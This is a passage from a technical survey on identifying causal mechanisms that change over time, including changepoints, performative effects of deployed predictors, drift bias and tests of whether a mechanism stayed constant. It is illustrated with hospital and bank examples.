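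$$X_t^d=f^{(k,r)}\big(\mathrm{pa}(X_t^d),N_t^d\big),$$

where $k$ is the context, $r$ is the regime and $N$ is noise. The functions can have almost any smooth shape. Two hospitals in the same context share a mechanism, and so do two separate winters in the same regime.

The method prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data:

$$\min\ \sum_X\sum_{k,r}L\big(X_r^k\mid \mathrm{pa}(X_r^k)\big).$$

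$L$ is a length in bits, including the bits needed to describe each function. Adding a function is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the function's own description.

The algorithm starts with no arrows and repeats three steps. First, it fits the functions to a short initial period, uses them to predict the rest of the data, and places a changepoint where the errors change. It then repeats this from that changepoint. Second, it tests which periods and which datasets have the same mechanism, and groups them. Third, it searches for the arrows that shorten the description most. The results usually stop changing within three rounds.

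Mameche and colleagues prove that the score identifies the true model given unlimited data and strong assumptions. There must be no unrecorded common causes, arrows must never change direction, and each regime must last a minimum time. All datasets must also change on the same dates, an assumption that would fail if hospitals adopted a new predictor in different months.

In simulations, the method generally did better than its competitors at finding both changepoints and arrows. In data from 307 European river catchments, it detected an effect of rain on the next day's river flow that varies in strength by region. At two German sites where researchers measure the exchange of energy and gases between plants and air, it assigned most years from 2000 to 2009 to a single mechanism, with exceptions in 2003 and 2006. Mameche and colleagues attribute these exceptions to abnormal weather, such as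 the drought of 2003. The result is plausible, but there is no known answer to check it against.

*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) also allows regimes to recur and arrows to change direction between them. The algorithm first assigns time points to regimes at random, then alternates between learning a graph for each regime and moving each time point to the regime that predicts it best. It predicts each variable from its Markov blanket (the variable's parents, its children and the children's other parents). This makes the assignment less sensitive to a misdirected arrow than using parents alone.

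On simulated series with six variables and 600 time points, the algorithm assigned 1.27% of the points to the wrong regime when there were two regimes and 0.81% when there were three. Its F1 scores for arrows were 0.73 and 0.66, the highest of the methods compared, though some of the other methods made fewer regime errors. In 2,100 minutes of data from an IT monitoring system, it roughly located a 100-minute anomaly that an expert had marked, and its F1 score for the normal regime was 0.53.

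The user must specify the number of regimes. When Zan and colleagues asked for three in the IT data, the algorithm added one at the boundary between normal and abnormal operation. The theory also requires the regimes to have different Markov blankets, and the simulations guaranteed this. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about a deployed predictor whose network keeps the same arrows while the risks change. The comparison left out SpaceTime because it takes too long to run.

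### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

| Pattern of change | Model to try first |
|---|---|
| Sudden and lasting, such as a new treatment guideline | Changepoints, coupled if neighbouring regimes are likely to be similar |
| Gradual, such as slowly changing attitudes to debt | A random walk, or a trend if the direction is steady |
| Recurring, with a known cause such as the season | The cause as a parent, with tied parameters |
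| Recurring, with an unknown cause | A hidden regime variable |
| Different in each slice, in no particular order | A common prior |

The wrong choice can leave estimates inaccurate for months. Suppose the risk in a cell jumps by 10 points, and the hospital uses the random walk with $g=0.24$. Its estimate is 7.6 points too low in the first month after the jump, 4.4 in the third and 1.9 in the sixth. A changepoint model can discard the old data as soon as it detects the jump.

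Conversely, suppose the risk rises by half a point every month for two years. A model with a changepoint after 12 months estimates one risk for the whole second year, so its estimate for the last month is almost 3 points too low. It also implies that the risk has stopped rising.

When change recurs, the gain comes from reusing old data. Three winter months contain about 94 patients per cell, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points. A model that treats a second winter as the same regime can pool the data from both, which reduces the standard error to 2.9 points.

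### A changepoint at every model update

An institution knows when it replaced its predictor, so it can put a changepoint at each update, but the difference between regimes is not necessarily the new version's effect. Suppose the hospital deploys a new version in month 13, and the risk in a cell rises from 20% to 26%. The new version may have caused the whole increase, a shortage of nurses that began in the same month may have caused it, or the shortage may have added 8 points while the new version removed 2. The two fitted tables are the same in all three cases. Data on more patients from the same months would only make the estimate of the 6-point increase more precise.

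Fixing the change times in advance can also hide changes that happen between updates. Robinson and Hartemink found an example in brain recordings from zebra finches that heard two seconds of either birdsong or white noise. An earlier analysis had assumed that the network changed only when the sound started and stopped. When Robinson and Hartemink instead estimated the change times from the data, they found both of these changes and, for song only, a third 300 to 400 milliseconds after the sound started.

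If the hospital did the same, it might find that the risk began to rise in month 10. The new version can't have caused the rise before it was deployed, unless staff changed their behaviour in anticipation. But if the estimated date is month 13, the hospital still can't separate drift from the effect of the new version.

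## What can no longer be identified when mechanisms vary over time

The hospital can't use more data to determine whether the new version or a nurse shortage raised its readmission risk. The problems below are of the same kind, so they would remain however many patients the hospital discharged each month.

### One slice with a deterministic predictor

As the earlier lending example showed, a deterministic predictor hides the outcome mechanism even within a single slice, where nothing has had time to drift. The general argument from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues is short. Let $M(x,\hat y)$ be the mean outcome among people with features $x$ if someone sets their prediction to $\hat y$. With the predictor $f$ in use, define

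$$h(x,\hat y)=M\big(x,f(x)\big),$$

which ignores the value of $\hat y$. Everyone in the data has $\hat y=f(x)$, so $h$ and $M$ agree for all of them. But if the institution replaces $f$, then $h$ implies that outcomes stay the same, while $M$ implies that they change.

When a deployed predictor closely matches the features' direct effect on the outcome, a regression that includes the prediction can be less accurate under a different predictor than one that leaves it out. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used census income data to simulate outcomes equal to $\beta^\top X+\alpha\hat Y$ plus noise, where the predictor was a linear model close to $\beta^\top X$. They regressed the outcome on the features and the prediction for 200,000 people and obtained $(1+\alpha)\hat Y$, which wrongly attributes the features' direct effect to the prediction. Under a very different predictor, this model had a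 large error whatever the value of $\alpha$. A model without the prediction had a smaller error, which grew with $\alpha$.

The same difficulty arises when a controller sets a system's input from its output. According to *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), such a system cannot be identified if the feedback is constant and no outside disturbance enters the loop.

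### Three exceptions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which a single slice is enough.

In the first case, the predictions are partly random. The old version must be able to give each person any prediction that the new version might give them, a condition the paper calls output overlap. Some institutions add noise to predictions to protect privacy, and noise from a Laplace distribution can take any value, so it satisfies the condition for every new version. Noise of at most 5 percentage points would let a hospital evaluate a version that changes scores by 3 points, but not one that changes them by 20. In the simulations, even a little noise was enough with 200,000 observations, but with 5,000, the errors grew as the new version's predictions moved further from the old one's.

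If a lender randomized its predictions, it would also randomize interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation is an obstacle to this. Other sources of randomness can sometimes replace randomized predictions. If a prediction affects outcomes only through a decision, randomness in the decision is enough. Measurement error can also help, because two students of equal ability may get different test scores and therefore different predictions, but the analyst then needs to know how the error behaves.

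The second exception is a predictor that is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the mean outcome is $bx+a\hat y$ and the predictor is $\hat y=0.5x+0.1x^2$. The mean outcome given $x$ is then

$$(b+0.5a)\,x+0.1a\,x^2 .$$

If the data show $0.55x-0.03x^2$, the quadratic term gives $a=-0.3$, and the linear term then gives $b=0.7$. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a predictor overparameterised, meaning it is not a multiple of any function that could describe the direct effect. They confirmed this with small neural networks. When a network with three hidden units generated the direct effect, including the prediction began to help once the predictor had more than three hidden units.

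This method depends on knowing that the direct effect is linear. If it could be curved, $a=0$ with a direct effect of $0.55x-0.03x^2$ would fit equally well. A large modern predictor is probably more complicated than the process it predicts, but the analyst has to assume this and can't confirm it with data from one deterministic version.

The third exception is a predictor with only a few possible outputs. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose severity score is above 6. Readmission risk rises smoothly with severity to 24% just below 6, then drops to 16% just above it. Nothing else changes abruptly at that point, so the flag must lower the risk by 8 percentage points for patients near the threshold. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If the flag has the same effect on everyone, the hospital has identified the whole outcome mechanism. But if the flag helps sicker patients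 more, the 8-point reduction applies only near the threshold.

Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, work out exactly what an analyst must assume to identify the average effect of treatment. The effect is identifiable if and only if any two models that the assumptions allow, and that agree wherever the data contain the relevant cases, also imply the same average outcomes for the population. Earlier work on discontinuity designs needed strong linearity assumptions to find the average effect for everyone. Cai and colleagues show that it is enough for the expected outcomes, with and without treatment, to be polynomials in the features, because a polynomial's values on an interval determine it everywhere.

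Extrapolating in this way takes a lot of data. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' general guarantee for such designs, the sufficient sample size grows with at least the fourth power of the precision, so halving the error multiplies it by 16 or more. The result also depends on the polynomial assumption holding where nobody can check it. They recommend using these methods to plan small updates, then observing what happens before going further.

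### What a second slice adds

Tying the outcome mechanism across slices can identify it without any of these exceptions. Let $x$ be a severity index and let the outcome be the number of days a patient spends in hospital over the next year. The mean outcome is $bx+a\hat y$, and version $t$ predicts $\hat y=\theta_tx$, so the analyst observes

$$\mathbb E[Y_t\mid x]=(b+a\theta_t)\,x .$$

One slice identifies only the slope $b+a\theta_t$, and infinitely many pairs $(a,b)$ give the same slope. For example, if $\theta_1=0.5$ and the observed slope is 0.55, the predictions may have no effect ($a=0$, $b=0.55$), or each predicted day may prevent 0.3 days in hospital ($a=-0.3$, $b=0.70$).

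Now suppose the hospital deploys a version with $\theta_2=1.0$ and observes a slope of 0.40. If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both slices,

$$a=\frac{0.40-0.55}{1.0-0.5}=-0.30,\qquad b=0.55+0.30\times0.5=0.70 .$$

Within each slice, the predictor is deterministic and there is no overlap. Across the two slices, patients with the same severity receive different predictions, and parameter tying lets the analyst compare these patients.

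If $b$ can change, the comparison no longer identifies $a$. With $a=-0.40$, and $b$ rising from 0.75 to 0.80 because patients are becoming sicker in ways the index doesn't measure, the slopes are again $0.75-0.20=0.55$ and $0.80-0.40=0.40$. The slopes are also 0.55 and 0.40 if $a=0$ and $b$ falls from 0.55 to 0.40. The analyst therefore can't tell from these data whether the predictor prevents four days in hospital for every ten it predicts, or none.

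More slices don't necessarily help, because each one adds an equation but may also add an unknown:

| Assumption | Unknowns after $T$ slices | Do the $T$ slopes determine $a$? |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ tied | 2 | Yes, if two versions have different $\theta$ |
| $a$ tied, $b$ follows a straight line over time | 3 | Yes, from three slices, unless $\theta$ also follows a straight line |
| $a$ tied, $b$ free | $T+1$ | No |
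| $b$ tied, $a$ free | $T+1$ | Yes for every slice with a predictor, if the data include a slice without one |
| $a$ and $b$ free | $2T$ | No |

In the second row, a bank that raises $\theta$ by the same amount every quarter can't separate the effect of those increases from a steady trend, even after fifty quarters. In the fourth row, a slice without a predictor has $\theta=0$, so its slope is $b$. Suppose the slope is 0.70 before deployment, 0.55 with $\theta=0.5$, and 0.50 with $\theta=1.0$. Then $a$ was $-0.30$ under the first version and $-0.20$ under the second, which could mean that staff were paying less attention to the predictions.

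### The bias from ignoring drift

To see how large the error can be, write $s_t=b_t+a\theta_t$ for the observed slope. Subtracting one slice from the next gives

$$s_2-s_1=(b_2-b_1)+a(\theta_2-\theta_1).$$

An analyst who ties $b$ divides the left side by $\theta_2-\theta_1$ and obtains

$$\hat a=a+\frac{b_2-b_1}{\theta_2-\theta_1}.$$

The second term is the bias. If the true values are $a=-0.40$, $b_1=0.75$ and $b_2=0.80$, it equals $0.05/0.5=0.10$, which is why the analyst finds $-0.30$.

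Small updates magnify the bias. If the hospital changes $\theta$ by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same drift produces a bias of 1.0. Updates tend to shrink with repeated retraining. With $a=-0.3$, $b=0.7$ and $\theta_1=0.5$, retraining gives $\theta_2=0.55$, $\theta_3=0.535$ and $\theta_4=0.5395$. If $b$ rises by 0.01 at only one of these three updates, the estimate of $a$ from that update is off by 0.2 for the first, $-0.67$ for the second or 2.2 for the third.

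Sampling error is also larger when the update is smaller, but more data can reduce it. If each slope has a standard error of 0.01, an update of 0.05 gives $\hat a$ a standard error of 0.28. With a hundred times as many patients, that falls to 0.028. The error of 0.2 from drift stays the same, so a very large hospital could report an estimate that is precise but badly wrong.

Small updates keep the reduced-form relation nearly constant, which makes next quarter's forecast safer, but the institution learns little from them about what a large update would do. Lee and Zrnic point out that earlier methods for improving a predictor through successive deployments assumed a fixed distribution map, so those methods don't account for drift during the search.

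### Limiting the drift instead of excluding it

An analyst who can't rule out drift may still be willing to assume a bound on it. If $b$ changes by at most $\delta$ between the slices, then $a$ lies within $\delta/|\theta_2-\theta_1|$ of the tied estimate. With $\delta=0.05$ and the original update of 0.5, $a$ is between $-0.40$ and $-0.20$.

*Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2024) uses limits of this kind in studies of eligibility thresholds, where another influence at the same threshold may change over time. The paper also suggests reporting a breakdown value, the largest change at which the conclusion still holds. In the hospital example, the conclusion that the predictions reduce hospital days holds as long as $b$ changed by less than 0.15, the observed change in slope, because drift of that size could explain the whole change. An update of 0.05 with the same effect would move the slope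 by only 0.015, so even slight drift would leave the sign of $a$ in doubt.

One way to set the limit, which *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) adapts from earlier work in econometrics, is to assume that drift after a change is at most $M$ times the largest drift before it. The hospital could estimate the earlier drift from slices in which it kept the same version. If patients and staff respond to a new version at once, any change in the slope in those slices must be drift. If the slope never changed by more than 0.02 there, and the analyst allows twice that at the update ($M = 2$), $a$ is between $-0.38$ and $-0.22$.

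If staff hear about the new version and change how they work before it arrives, the earlier movements combine drift with anticipation. The paper shows that the data then don't identify the earlier drift either, so this approach also requires the analyst to assume a limit on how much people anticipate.

### Interventions in a dynamic causal network

The linear example has only two unknown coefficients. Blondel and colleagues ask more generally whether, in a network of any form, the analyst can use passive observation alone to compute an intervention's effect on later slices.

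Let $V_t$ be all the recorded variables in slice $t$, and let someone set a variable $X$ in slice $t_x$. Assume for now that unrecorded common causes act only within a slice. If every transition follows the same matrix $T$, Blondel and colleagues' first theorem gives the distribution in a later slice $t_y$ as

$$P(V_{t_y}\mid \mathrm{do}(X))=T^{n}A\,T^{m}\,P(V_{t_0}).$$

The formula, read from right to left, starts with a known distribution in slice $t_0$ and applies the $m$ ordinary transitions that lead to the slice before the intervention. These transitions are ordinary because an intervention can't affect the past. The matrix $A$ then covers the two steps from the slice before the intervention to the slice after it, and $n$ more ordinary transitions lead to slice $t_y$.

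Only $A$ involves the intervention. To find it, the analyst gives a standard algorithm the causal graph of four slices: the two before the intervention, the slice of the intervention and the one after. The algorithm either returns a formula that uses only observed probabilities or reports failure. If it succeeds, the effect is identifiable in every later slice. If it fails, the effect may still be identifiable, because a variable that has no influence on the outcome of interest can cause the failure. Blondel and colleagues therefore give a second version that considers only the outcome's causes, and they prove that this version finds a formula whenever one exists.

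None of this requires time-homogeneity. If the transitions vary, products replace the powers:

$$P(V_{t_y}\mid \mathrm{do}(X))=\Big(\prod_{i=t_x+1}^{t_y-1}T_i\Big)\,A\,\Big(\prod_{i=t_0}^{t_x-2}T_i\Big)\,P(V_{t_0}),$$

with later matrices to the left of earlier ones. However, the analyst now has to know each $T_i$. A bank with thousands of customers per slice can estimate the past ones separately. A city with a single traffic history sees each transition only once, so it can't estimate them without some form of tying, however long it keeps records. Neither has any data on future transitions, and if the intervention itself lies in the future, $A$ depends on unobserved transitions as well.

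In the earlier bank example, half of the customers are in arrears, and each customer's status carries over to the next month with probability 0.9. If the bank clears everyone's arrears in one month and the transitions stay constant, 10% of customers are in arrears after one month, 18% after two and 24.4% after three. But if the carry-over probability falls to 0.5 after the first month, half of the customers are in arrears again by the second. The bank's records from before the intervention are the same in both cases.

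Effects can still be identified when transitions vary, if the analyst knows the schedule. In an example from Blondel and colleagues, drivers choose between two roads according to recent delays, with one transition matrix for weekdays and another for weekends. If the authorities alter the traffic on one road on a Thursday, the analyst can compute the effect on Saturday's delays because the weekend matrix can be learned from past weekends.

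### Static and dynamic confounders

A confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects two recorded ones. Blondel and colleagues call it static if both of those variables belong to the same slice, as when today's weather affects today's traffic on both roads. It is dynamic if they belong to different slices. (A slice here is long enough to contain the slowest direct effect.)

With static confounders, the recorded state of a slice contains everything in the past that matters for the next slice, so the ordinary transitions resume after an intervention. With dynamic confounders, the recorded state is also evidence about hidden causes that are still active, and an intervention changes what we can infer from the state about those causes.

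Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have insecure jobs, which the bank doesn't record. The probability of missing a payment depends on the job and on the previous month:

| | After a payment | After a missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Insecure job | 0.4 | 0.6 |

These four numbers never change. In the long run, 20.8% of the borrowers who pay in one month miss the next payment. If the bank covers everyone's payment for one month, and we assume this affects borrowers just as paying would, 25% of them miss a payment the following month. Normally 36% of those who have just paid have insecure jobs, but this time half do, because the bank paid for everyone. Among those who pay in the following month, 22% miss the next payment. The figure is 21.1% a month later and gradually returns to 20.8%.

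The observed transition therefore varies after the intervention, even though every mechanism is constant. An analyst who copied the recorded transition would forecast 20.8% for the first month, which would be correct only if no hidden cause linked the months.

For networks with dynamic confounders, Blondel and colleagues replace the later powers of $T$ with matrices $M_t$ that describe each transition after the intervention:

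$$P(V_{t_y}\mid \mathrm{do}(X))=M_{t_y}\cdots M_{t_x+2}\,A\,T^{m}\,P(V_{t_0}).$$

Each $M_t$ must be identifiable separately, so the analyst has to rerun the algorithm for every later slice, on a longer stretch of the network each time. The complete version of the method also requires that the chain of hidden causes leading from the intervened variable end after finitely many slices. The borrowers' job insecurity violates this requirement because it links a variable to its own future values indefinitely.

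### When retraining follows the drift

Retraining can turn lasting drift into a dynamic confounder of the predictor. Suppose a nurse shortage lengthens hospital stays this quarter and next. This quarter's stays enter the training data and raise the next version's predictions, while the shortage directly lengthens next quarter's stays. High predictions and long stays then occur together even if the predictions have no effect on stays.

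The linear example shows how much this matters. With retraining, each new $\theta$ equals the last observed slope, so $\theta_{t+1}=b_t+a\theta_t$. Let $b_t$ vary around a fixed mean, with a share $\rho$ of each deviation carrying over to the next slice and a fresh random shock added. An analyst who regresses the observed slopes on $\theta_t$ over an unlimited number of slices obtains

$$\frac{a+\rho}{1+a\rho}.$$

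If $\rho=0$, the regression correctly gives $a$. The shocks then serve as experiments, because each one changes the next version of the predictor without directly affecting the next slice. But if $\rho=0.8$ and $a=-0.3$, the regression gives 0.66. The analyst would conclude that predictions of long stays cause long stays, when in fact they prevent them.

Modelling the drift explicitly doesn't fully solve the problem. Substituting one equation into the other gives

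$$\theta_{t+1}=c+(a+\rho)\,\theta_t-a\rho\,\theta_{t-1}+\text{shock},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Swapping $a$ and $\rho$ leaves this equation unchanged. The data reveal the numbers $-0.3$ and 0.8, but not which one is the effect of the predictions and which is the persistence of the drift. An analyst who knows that nurse shortages tend to last can settle the matter, since a negative $\rho$ would mean that good and bad quarters alternate. That knowledge has to come from outside the data.

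*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) similarly uses outside shocks to study how digital platforms affect what their users consume. It models consumption over time and gives conditions under which the effect can be identified without random actions by the platform. An earlier version of the paper requires that consumption vary for outside reasons and that the platform respond to it suitably. In the hospital example, the shocks provide the outside variation and the retraining is the response. The case of $\rho=0.8$ shows why the duration of the outside influences also matters.

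### Known changes can help

Changes over time can help with identification. In the two-slice example, the hospital could learn $a$ and $b$ because it changed $\theta$ while they stayed fixed. If it had never updated its predictor, it would have learned neither.

Battistelli and Tesi (2015), in *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems*, prove a general result of this kind in control theory. They consider a linear system with $M$ unknown constant parameters, which a single fixed controller may leave unidentifiable. Under mild conditions, switching among almost any $2M+1$ controllers identifies the parameters. That would mean five controllers for the two unknowns $a$ and $b$, but the bound covers much more complicated systems, and simple ones can need fewer. The controllers can also keep the system stable, so the engineer doesn't have to disturb it with test signals.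 By analogy, a hospital might learn from a series of predictor versions that are all good enough to use. Randomising predictions or introducing versions at different sites on different dates would give it more informative variation. But the theorem assumes that the system stays constant while the controllers change.

A measured change in behaviour can even reveal the effect of a version that nobody has deployed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, show how to do this with a relation that conditions on the action, like the one discussed earlier. If patients with the same features and treatment $A$ face the same risk whichever version is in use,

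$$\mathbb E[Y\mid x,\text{new version}]=\sum_{a}P(a\mid x,\text{new version})\;\mathbb E[Y\mid x,a,\text{old version}].$$

Suppose patients with certain features have a 30% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated. Doctors treat half of them under the old version, so the observed risk is 20%. To learn how the new version would change this risk, the hospital can show the new version's predictions to one doctor and record what treatment that doctor would choose, while a colleague who hasn't seen those predictions makes the real decision. If the first doctor would treat 80% of these patients, the risk under the new version would be $0.2\times30\%+0.8\times10\%=14\%$.

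The old data must also contain every combination of features and treatment that would occur under the new version. Boeken and colleagues' simulation does not fully meet this condition. Everyone above a risk threshold receives treatment and nobody below it does, so the data contain no untreated people at high risk. The method correctly predicts that naive retraining would raise the rate of bad outcomes by about 47 percentage points, but only because the fitted curve happens to remain accurate past the threshold.

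Blondel and colleagues apply the same principle to whole networks. In their example, one province has tested a traffic policy and another wants to know what the policy would do there. The provinces share a causal graph but differ in tolls and traffic lights. The analyst marks the variables whose mechanisms differ, and an algorithm looks for a formula that combines the first province's experiment with ordinary observations from the second. An analyst could treat two periods in one hospital the same way, marking the mechanisms that changed between them. The formula is valid only if the unmarked mechanisms stayed the same. Invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for relations that hold under changing conditions, can sometimes help check this.

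## Testing on existing data whether a mechanism stayed the same

An analyst who assumes that a mechanism stayed constant can check this assumption against the records of past time slices. The check can reveal a change, but showing that nothing important changed takes far more data.

### Comparing the tied and untied fits

The analyst first chooses the mechanism. Once predictions are in use, this should be $P(Y\mid X,\hat Y)$ and not the reduced-form relation $P(Y\mid X)$. The analyst then fits the mechanism twice, once with a single table for all slices and once with a table for each slice. If $\ell$ is the highest log-likelihood each fit achieves, the test statistic is

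$$G=2\,(\ell_{\text{untied}}-\ell_{\text{tied}}).$$

*Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957) derives tests of this kind for the hypothesis that transition probabilities are constant. If the hypothesis is true and the samples are large, $G$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(T-1)K$ degrees of freedom, one for each extra parameter in the untied model.

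If the hospital with 24 months of data isn't using a predictor yet, the outcome's only parents are the four yes-or-no risk factors. The test then has $23\times16=368$ degrees of freedom and rejects constancy at the 5% level if $G$ exceeds about 414.

The test can detect changes that leave the monthly rate flat, as in the earlier arrears example. Suppose half of a bank's 1,000 customers are in arrears, and the probability that a customer's status carries over falls from 0.90 in one month to 0.85 in the next. If the data match these probabilities, $G$ is about 11.5, which is above the threshold of 6.0 for two degrees of freedom.

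After a rejection, the analyst can locate the change, because $G$ is a sum of contributions from individual cells. If most of $G$ comes from one combination of risk factors, the analyst can untie that row and keep the rest tied. If all rows moved together after a certain month, a common shift or a changepoint would fit better.

Small cells make the chi-square approximation unreliable. *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) describes tests that use simulation instead, holding fixed the counts that determine the estimated transition probabilities. The hospital could do something similar by randomly shuffling the outcomes among patients in the same cell, regardless of month, and recalculating $G$ each time. If the mechanism is constant, the original $G$ should be similar to the values from the shuffled data.

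A deterministic predictor limits what the test can compare. Suppose each version labels every combination of risk factors as high or low risk, and a new version in month 13 changes the label for four of the 16 combinations. Each of those four has one label before the update and the other after it, so none of their rows in the table has data from both periods. The test can check whether the mechanism stayed the same only for the other 12 combinations. Comparing the four that changed requires an assumption about the form of the mechanism, such as a linear effect of the prediction.

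### When the date of the change is unknown

If the analyst suspects a change at a known date, comparing the slices before and after it uses only $K$ degrees of freedom. If the date is unknown, the analyst can calculate the statistic for every possible date and take the largest value. This maximum needs a higher threshold because the largest of many values is more likely to be high by chance. With 23 possible dates and one parameter, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for a standardised difference $z$ from 1.96 to 3.07. This is stricter than necessary because tests for neighbouring dates use almost the same data. Simulation gives a more accurate threshold.

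Boldea, Cornea-Madeira and Hall (2018), in *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests*, also consider tests of $\ell$ changes against $\ell+1$, which an analyst can apply in sequence, adding changepoints until the test no longer rejects. The paper covers regressions in which some inputs are correlated with unrecorded causes of the outcome, as predictions are when retraining follows drift. The usual thresholds for such regressions fail if the process that generates those inputs has itself changed. This limitation is serious for a predictor because every update changes how its predictions are generated. The paper instead takes the threshold from artificial datasets that keep the changes in the inputs but have a constant outcome equation.

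These tests look for sudden changes. *On Time-Varying VAR Models* (Yan, Gao and Peng, 2021) instead lets all coefficients vary smoothly and tests whether particular ones are constant. A hospital could use this approach to test whether the effect of its predictions stayed the same while the baseline risk drifted.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Suppose the risk in one cell rises from 20% to 26%. With about 31 patients in the cell each month, the difference between two months has a standard error of 0.106, so the expected value of $z$ is

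$$\frac{0.26-0.20}{0.106}\approx0.56 .$$

A test at the 5% level would miss this change 91% of the time. The hospital would need about 770 patients per cell each month to detect it with 80% probability. Comparing two 12-month halves raises the expected $z$ to 1.95, which gives only an even chance of detection.

The result also depends on how many parameters the analyst leaves free. The table shows approximate chances of detecting the same rise if it occurs after month 12.

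| Where the risk rises | Comparison | Degrees of freedom | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | That cell, two adjacent months | 1 | 9% |
| One cell | That cell, two halves | 1 | 50% |
| One cell | All cells, all 24 months | 368 | 7% |
| All 16 cells | All cells, all 24 months | 368 | 68% |
| All 16 cells | All cells, two halves | 16 | Over 99% |

The general test with 368 degrees of freedom is therefore a poor way to look for a change in one kind of patient. An analyst looking for a particular change, such as a shift at an update, should test for that change directly.

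Some very large changes are also hard to detect. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, simulated two variables over 100 periods and changed every coefficient for the last quarter. The changes were much larger than is plausible in a real economy, but they left the variables' long-run means the same. A Chow test, which compares a regression's coefficients before and after a given date, detected the change less than 13% of the time. When they changed only the intercepts, by five standard deviations of the noise, the test almost always detected it. This smaller change was easier to detect because it moved the long-run means and so pushed the forecast errors consistently in one direction.

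### Showing that a change is small

In equivalence testing, the analyst first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest change that would not matter for the decision at hand. Instead of the usual null hypothesis of no change, the test uses the null hypothesis that the mechanism changed by $\Delta$ or more. At the 5% level, the analyst rejects this hypothesis if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

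Suppose the hospital could tolerate a change of 3 percentage points. If the risk in a cell is about 20%, the confidence interval for the difference between the two halves extends 4.8 points either way, so the hospital can't establish equivalence for that cell even if the two observed rates are identical. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the risk hasn't changed, it would need about 3,000 patients per cell in each half, eight times as many as it has.

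The interval for the average over all cells extends only 1.2 points either way, so the hospital can establish equivalence if the observed average changed by less than 1.8 points. However, the average could stay stable while one cell rises and another falls.

With an ordinary test and an equivalence test together, the hospital may find evidence of a change that matters, evidence that any change is too small to matter, or too little evidence for either conclusion. Small cells will often provide too little evidence, and the hospital then has to decide whether to tie them using knowledge from outside the data or the gain in accuracy from pooling.

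### Testing many mechanisms

If the hospital tests 16 cells separately at the 5% level and the tests are independent, it has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for $z$ from 1.96 to 2.95. The chance of detecting the six-point rise between the two halves then falls from 50% to about 16%.

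The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, even if the tests are correlated. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i\,\alpha}{m\,(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m)},$$

and reports the first $i$ as changes. For $\alpha=0.05$ and 16 tests, a single p-value has to be below about 0.0009 if none of the others is small.

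These corrections guard against falsely claiming that a mechanism changed, but they make a passed test even weaker evidence for tying it. An analyst who wants to show that all 16 cells are equivalent needs no correction, because each cell has to pass its own equivalence test.

### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction uses tests of constancy to find an outcome's causes. It assumes that the outcome's distribution given its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2018) extends the method to ordered data in which the times of the changes are unknown.

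For a set $S$ of possible causes, the hypothesis is that

$$Y_t=\mu+X_t^S\beta+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

with the same $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ at every time, and with independent noise. The inputs $X_t$ can change in any way.

To test a set of inputs, the analyst fits one regression to all the data and divides the residuals by their overall size. The analyst then splits the data into blocks at a grid of dates, regresses the scaled residuals on the inputs within each block, and compares the coefficients and the remaining variance between blocks. The threshold comes from simulation. If the hypothesis is true, the distribution of the scaled residuals depends only on the inputs, so the analyst can replace the outcome with random normal noise and repeat the calculation many times. The simulation accounts for the overlap between the comparisons.

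Regressing the residuals on the inputs is necessary because a plot of residuals over time may not show that an effect has reversed. In one of Pfister and colleagues' examples, the effect of $X$ is $+1$ for the first 100 observations and $-1$ for the next 100. The pooled regression estimate is about zero, and the residuals look the same in both periods, so the change is visible only in how they relate to $X$.

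The method repeats the test for every possible set and keeps the variables that appear in all the accepted sets. If the true causes satisfy the hypothesis, a 5% test gives at least a 95% chance that the result contains only true causes. When power is low, the test accepts too many sets, so the method identifies few causes or none, but it is still unlikely to include a false one. This guarantee doesn't protect an analyst who ties a mechanism because its set was accepted, since low power makes a wrong tie more likely. Rejecting a set that should contain all the causes is more informative for tying, because it suggests that the mechanism changed or that the model is wrong.

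Pfister and colleagues simulated a system in which two variables cause the outcome and a third is its effect, with changes at two random dates. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of five sample sizes from 100 to 500. The method identified the true causes more often as the samples grew, and not knowing the dates reduced its power only slightly. But when the changes came at observations 15 and 30 of 200, even a version that knew the dates identified one of the two causes in only about 20% of the datasets.

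They also applied the method to monthly data on the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc from 1999 to 2017. Of nine candidate causes, the Swiss National Bank's foreign-currency investments and Swiss GDP had the strongest support. Both were significant in three of the five tests when the model included four months of past values, while the other two tests had too little power. The result for foreign-currency investments is plausible, because the bank uses them to weaken the franc. The GDP result is less convincing, because they measured GDP in euros and adjusted it with the monthly exchange rate, so the GDP series may partly reflect the exchange rate itself.

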